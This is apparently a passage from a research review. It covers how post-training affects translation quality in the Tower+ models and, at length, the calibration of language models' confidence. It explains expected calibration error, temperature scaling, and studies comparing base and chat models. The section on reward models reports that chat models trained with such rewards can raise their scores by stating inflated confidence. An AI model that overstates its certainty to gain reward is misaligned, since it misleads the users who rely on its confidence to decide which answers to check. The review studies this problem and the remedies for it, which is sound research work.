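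*Tower+* measures a trade-off in the opposite direction from InstructGPT's, in which training a model to translate can make it a worse general assistant. The table shows translation quality scores from XCOMET, a trained metric, averaged separately over seven widely used languages and over all 24 language variants tested. IFEval measures instruction following, and M-ArenaHard gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to one from the chat version of Qwen 2.5 72B.

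| Model | Translation, 7 languages | Translation, 24 variants | IFEval | M-ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower v2 70B | 86.4 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 4.0 |
| Tower+ 72B | 86.7 | 83.7 | 89.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (chat) | 84.7 | 76.6 | 88.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 82.7 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 61.2 |

Tower v2 translated about as well as GPT-4o in the seven languages but won only 4% of the general comparisons. Its successor, Tower+, translated nearly as well as Tower v2 and won 54.5%. Tower+ has a different base model as well as different training, so the table can't show how much each change contributed, but it does show that a developer can largely avoid the trade-off between translation and general ability.

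Poor general ability can also impair translation. Two older specialist models, ALMA-R and GemmaX, failed to translate at all when the prompt contained extra instructions, such as how to write dates, so Rei and colleagues had to remove those instructions. Both models also often stopped after the first paragraph or two of a longer text. A test with short, plain sentences would not have revealed these failures.

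Rei and colleagues traced part of the trade-off to one stage of training. Starting from Gemma 2 9B, they compared a model that was only instruction-tuned with one that was first pretrained on another 32 billion tokens, a third of them from translated texts. The extra pretraining raised the XCOMET score by 0.77 points in the seven main languages and 3.3 points overall, but lowered the M-ArenaHard score.

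Rei and colleagues found that preference training, which had hurt translation in earlier studies, improved it. They used WPO, a weighted variant of DPO, which also raised scores for instruction following and general chat. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced no measurable change in translation. Its gain on IFEval disappeared when they removed badly formatted prompts from the training data.

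The training data is a likely reason for the difference from InstructGPT. About 22% of the Tower+ instruction data consists of translation and related tasks, while InstructGPT's training data included few translations. For preference training, professional linguists corrected an earlier model's translations, and Rei and colleagues used each corrected version as the preferred answer. The training method may matter too, since Rei and colleagues found that ordinary DPO improved translation little or not at all over instruction tuning alone.

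The scores may overstate the gain, because the developers used similar metrics for training and testing. They used COMET to choose many of the preferred and rejected translations, and measured the results mainly with XCOMET, a later metric from the same family. To limit this bias, they kept a pair only if MetricX and a language model both ranked the two translations in the same order as COMET. The stage-by-stage comparison also starts after instruction tuning, with no score for the original Gemma base model, so it would not show a loss from that first step.

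## Whether confidence still matches accuracy

Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable without changing its scores, as happened with GPT-4, whose average exam score hardly moved with RLHF. Users who can't check an answer need an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and software may need the same estimate to decide when to pass a question to a person. Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, which is one reason they disagree about how much damage post-training does.

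### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts N answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

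Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Low | 20 | 40% | 9 | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |

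The ECE is 11.5 points, usually written as 0.115. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and slightly underconfident in the last, and both kinds of error add to the ECE.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 67 answers right, so if it had reported 67% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0, but the confidence wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

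The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Some papers use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, and others use a smoothed version without groups. ECE values are therefore best compared within a single study.

Testers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to tokens, from the number it writes when asked how sure it is, or from wording such as "I think" or "certainly". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. A model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

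### Why a reward can spoil calibration

Next-token training penalizes both too much and too little confidence. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the answer to a type of question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model has no way to tell which. If it always gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1, or 0.98. If it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, the average loss is 0.67, the lowest possible.

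Rewarding a model for right answers pushes it towards certainty. If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, a model that answers A with probability q and earns one point for each right answer has an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, when the model always answers A with 100% confidence but is right 60% of the time.

Rewards based on human preferences push in the same direction, even with a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Answers that started at 60% and 40% would end at 99.6% and 0.4%, although the reward model predicts that people would prefer the first only about 52%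 of the time. Training normally stops well short of this optimum.

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss, so this argument gives no reason to expect it to harm calibration on text like its training examples.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, before and after post-training. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to each of the answer letters A, B, C and D. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074.

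The second value may understate how overconfident the model was in its chosen answers, because the plots cover all four options for each question, including the three the model didn't choose. If confidence in the chosen option is too high by d, confidence in the other three is too low by d in total, so the average error over the four options is 2d/4, or half of d. If OpenAI also calculated the ECE over all four options, a value of 0.074 means that confidence in the chosen answer was roughly 15 points too high.

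OpenAI used only one benchmark and measured confidence only by the probabilities of the answer letters. The MMLU tests of the small Google and Meta models showed that these probabilities can be a poor guide to what a chat model would write, so the plots may overstate the damage to GPT-4's written answers.

### What a single temperature can repair

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported similar damage to calibration in a helpful and harmless chat model, which Anthropic had trained with the same RLHF method as in its seven-size study. The model's calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 moved its calibration curves on three evaluations most of the way back to the diagonal.

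At that temperature, odds of 99 to 1 become about 6.3 to 1 (99 to the power 1/2.5), so a confidence of 99% falls to 86%, and one of 90% falls to 71%.

This repair applies a single temperature to every question. The temperature never changes which option is most probable, and it contains no information about which questions are hard. If it restores calibration, the chat model must still have been giving lower probabilities to answers that were more likely to be wrong, so RLHF had exaggerated the differences in confidence but not erased them.

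The formula for the KL penalty suggests when raising the temperature should undo the effect of training. If an answer's reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of its starting probability p (r = c ln p), then e^(r/β) equals p^(c/β), and training has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature can then reverse it. If some answers earn a higher reward for another reason, such as their style, no single temperature can undo the change.

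Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10 to 50% compared with earlier methods. This suggests that the distortion isn't uniform and that one temperature isn't always enough.

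Even a base model's calibration depends on the prompt. Anthropic's largest base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, and adding solved examples improved its calibration further. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", its calibration became much worse because it chose that option too rarely.

### Confidence in an answer, whatever its wording

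Token probabilities are hard to interpret when an answer can take many forms. A model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these replies understates its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

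Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward this kind of calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it could appear anyway. Suppose on questions where a model is 70% confident, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less probable on those questions would lower the model's next-token loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume, but don't fully prove, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn.

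The model has to begin such an adjustment with the first token, before it has written the answer. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but much less so for a long mathematics problem, where the answer depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. The explanation therefore predicts good calibration only for base models that answer directly, and not for models that reason first or models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

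The results of more than 650 tests were largely consistent with this. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and answered trivia and mathematics questions after seeing five solved examples. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the chat models were overconfident. According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, but the weaker claim in the results section, that post-training can break it, fits the varied results better.

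Reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, a base model's 50 solutions often gave several different answers, but the most common answer was almost always right. If the most common answer is right 98% of the time but appears in only 70% of the solutions, the model is badly calibrated, though in a fairly harmless way. Chat models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems.

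Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with instruction tuning only, and that same version after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the argument about training objectives, since only DPO departs from the next-token loss. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the data changed along with the objective.

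### When every sample gives the same answer

Agreement among sampled answers stops working as a measure of confidence if a model always gives the same answer, because its confidence is then 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers to each TruthfulQA question. (The title refers to a loss of variety, not to lower benchmark scores.) All ten answers were of one kind on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the chat version.

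On those questions, agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every answer the same confidence. In a larger run with 790 questions, the spread of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603 on such questions, which is only a little better than guessing.

The size of the increase depends on how Liu groups answers into kinds. The main method compares the word pairs in the answers, so it can count two wordings of one answer as two kinds. Base models tend to vary their wording more, which probably makes their answers look more diverse in meaning than they are. In the 790-question run, 40% of questions had only one kind of answer when Liu compared word pairs, but 79% did when Liu compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning.

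Other chat models showed much less of this effect. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 model, 4.0% for the DPO version of Mistral 7B that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, and 0.5% for an 8B model trained with Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe. Qwen3-14B is an extreme case, and the Tülu 3 result shows that a model can keep almost all of its variety, by this measure, after DPO and RLVR.

Liu attributes the loss to DPO, because the Mistral family went from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. These percentages are weak evidence, because they fit a test with 200 questions, where the last step would be a rise from three questions to eight, or about 1.5 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The token probabilities are stronger evidence. Their average entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell from 1.18 to 1.06 with instruction tuning and to 0.78 with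 DPO.

### Asking the model how sure it is

People who can't see a chat model's token probabilities can still ask it how confident it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for short answers to questions from trivia, science exams (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. The confidence the models stated was usually better calibrated than the probabilities of the answers. They also confirmed that the token probabilities of Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model were generally worse calibrated than those of its base model.

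Each cell in the table gives the ECE for three measures of confidence, in this order: agreement among ten sampled answers, confidence stated with a single guess, and confidence stated after the model listed four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
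| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Much of the gain comes from the prompt. On SciQ, asking for one guess and a confidence level helped GPT-4 very little, but asking for four guesses cut its ECE by about three quarters. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

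The comparison is also less direct than it seems, because the first number in each cell is an estimate from ten samples, not a token probability. When all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 100%, and adjusting the temperature cannot lower it. This may be why temperature adjustment only partly corrected these estimates, lowering ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ from 0.256 to 0.180, but nearly fixed the calibration of Anthropic's model, for which Kadavath and colleagues had exact token probabilities.

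On TriviaQA, Llama 2 Chat's stated confidence was closer to its overall accuracy than its sampled confidence was, but it did a worse job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues tested this separation by measuring how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.865 with sampled confidence and 0.793 with stated confidence. The difference was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 0.950 with sampled confidence, 0.937 with stated confidence when it gave one guess, and 0.959 when it gave four.

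These tests don't show whether RLHF improved or damaged stated confidence, since Tian and colleagues did not ask the base models to state their confidence. A before-and-after comparison by Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suggests damage. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. Two instruction-tuned models, one built on Llama 3 8B and the other Ai2's Tülu 2 7B, used a fairly wide range of ratings. After the first was trained with PPO and the second with DPO, their ratings clustered near the top.

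### Why reward models favour confident answers

Leng and colleagues traced this partly to the reward models. They added a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a random low rating (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when people had rejected the answer. A chat model trained with such a reward can raise its score by stating high confidence.

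A similar effect appears in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with a phrase that stresses certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. People relied on plain answers 86% of the time, on emphatic ones 89% and on hedged ones 10%, so a plain answer conveys almost as much certainty as an emphatic one. Changing the temperature repaired token probabilities, but even raising it to its maximum did not stop the tested models from preferring emphatic phrases to hedges.

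Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high ratings on answers people chose and low ratings on answers they rejected. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered the ECE by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

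Here r₀ is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer whose reward is one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8.

Both remedies reduced overconfidence, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Neither requires answers labeled right or wrong, which makes them easier to apply. But because they use a high reward as a sign of correctness, they would still reward high confidence in a fluent wrong answer that raters like.

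### Scoring the stated confidence

RLVR does check which answers are right, but it ordinarily rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q from 0 to 1 and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts.

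If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model outputs a confidence of 90%, the average reward is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9²), or −0.09. With a confidence of 40%, the average is 0.16, the highest possible for that answer. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is p² when the model's confidence is p. Since p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the average reward.

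A logarithmic penalty would also favour accurate confidence, but the model could then raise its reward by deliberately answering wrongly. An answer with a 40% chance of being correct would earn at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5 7B model on HotpotQA with each reward, without instruction tuning or a KL penalty. They first removed some or all of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions so that many had no reliable answer. The other tasks in the table are six sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

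| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy (%) | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the apparent improvement in calibration after ordinary RLVR came entirely from higher accuracy. The model's accuracy of 0.63 and its ECE of 0.37 add up to 1, as happens when a model states nearly 100% confidence every time. The same is true on the other tasks, but accuracy barely changed there, so the rise in confidence increased ECE. The AUROC of the stated confidence on HotpotQA was 0.50, so it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

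However, the base model's stated confidence was already a poor guide to its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.54, and its ECE of 0.53 was far worse than that of the model trained with the ordinary reward. The finding that base models are calibrated therefore applies to their probabilities, not to the confidence they state when asked.

Adding the Brier score to the reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. Prompting alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

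Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows that calibration can improve while benchmark accuracy falls. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly instruction-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This lowered the ECE on tasks outside mathematics from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on those tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that the tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

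### Has the damage been overestimated?

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, argue that earlier work may have exaggerated the harm to calibration. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on five sets of questions, before and after instruction tuning. They measured confidence by how consistent an answer's content was with ten other samples, rather than by token probabilities, and accuracy by how consistent it was with the reference answer. A language model judged both.

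Calibration worsened only a little by this measure, except on TruthfulQA. Wang and Holmes contrast this with the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B in Tian and colleagues' tests, where the ECE rose by 0.1 to 0.2 on all three question sets. They conclude that token-level results are a poor guide to confidence in the content of an answer.

The comparison changes the model as well as the measure. Llama 3.1 is a later generation than Llama 2, and its different pretraining or post-training could account for the smaller loss. Applying both measures to both pairs of models would show whether the model or the measure explains the difference. Measuring confidence over meanings makes sense, since users rarely care which wording a model picks, but it doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured it this way and still found many overconfident chat models.

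High accuracy may also hide some of the damage to calibration. A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can't raise ECE above 0.1 for a model that gets 90% of trivia questions right. It can raise ECE further on harder questions, where the model makes more errors.

By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, and they expect the problem to persist as long as developers train for accuracy alone. Their position paper contains no new experiments and cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence of the harm to calibration. That report supports the claim only for the probabilities one model assigns to answer letters. It also doesn't separate instruction tuning from RLHF, and the Mistral comparison suggests that the two have different effects.

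In direct tests, fine-tuning on a single task did not consistently improve or worsen how well models' confidence tracks the quality of their answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 measures of confidence on six models fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, 112 got worse and 104 got better. The study measured how well confidence ranks answers by quality, not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, so it can't show whether tuning made the models overconfident. Many of the changes may also come from the models learning to do the task. Between the first pass through the data and the last, only two of the 110 declines were statistically significant.

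### Which kinds of confidence survive

The evidence of harm is strongest for the probabilities that chat models assign to their answers after RLHF or DPO. This evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers, and covers both multiple-choice and free-form answers. Instruction tuning alone seems to do less damage. The damage to a particular chat model depends heavily on its training recipe, as the gap between Qwen3-14B and the Tülu 3 model shows.

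Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct when a model's more confident answers are still more likely to be right, and there is good evidence that this is true of many chat models. When Wang and Holmes had Llama 3.1 70B answer only the questions on which its samples agreed most, it was about as accurate as before instruction tuning, or more so. In Liu's tests, a 14B chat model solved 84.4% of GSM8K problems, and 93.2% of the half on which its token probabilities were least spread out. A developer with access to token probabilities and a few hundred marked answers can correct such a model's overconfidence by fitting a temperature. People who see only the text can't do this, and they can't distinguish a question on which every sample gives the same wrong answer from one the model reliably gets right.

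Stated confidence is a different case, because it may never have been reliable in small base models. Preference training tends to raise the stated numbers, and better prompts partly reverse this. Training with a reward that scores stated confidence can make it far more accurate than the base model's, but even this left an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks.

Developers could show how well their current models' confidence matches their accuracy by publishing the same pair of calibration plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.
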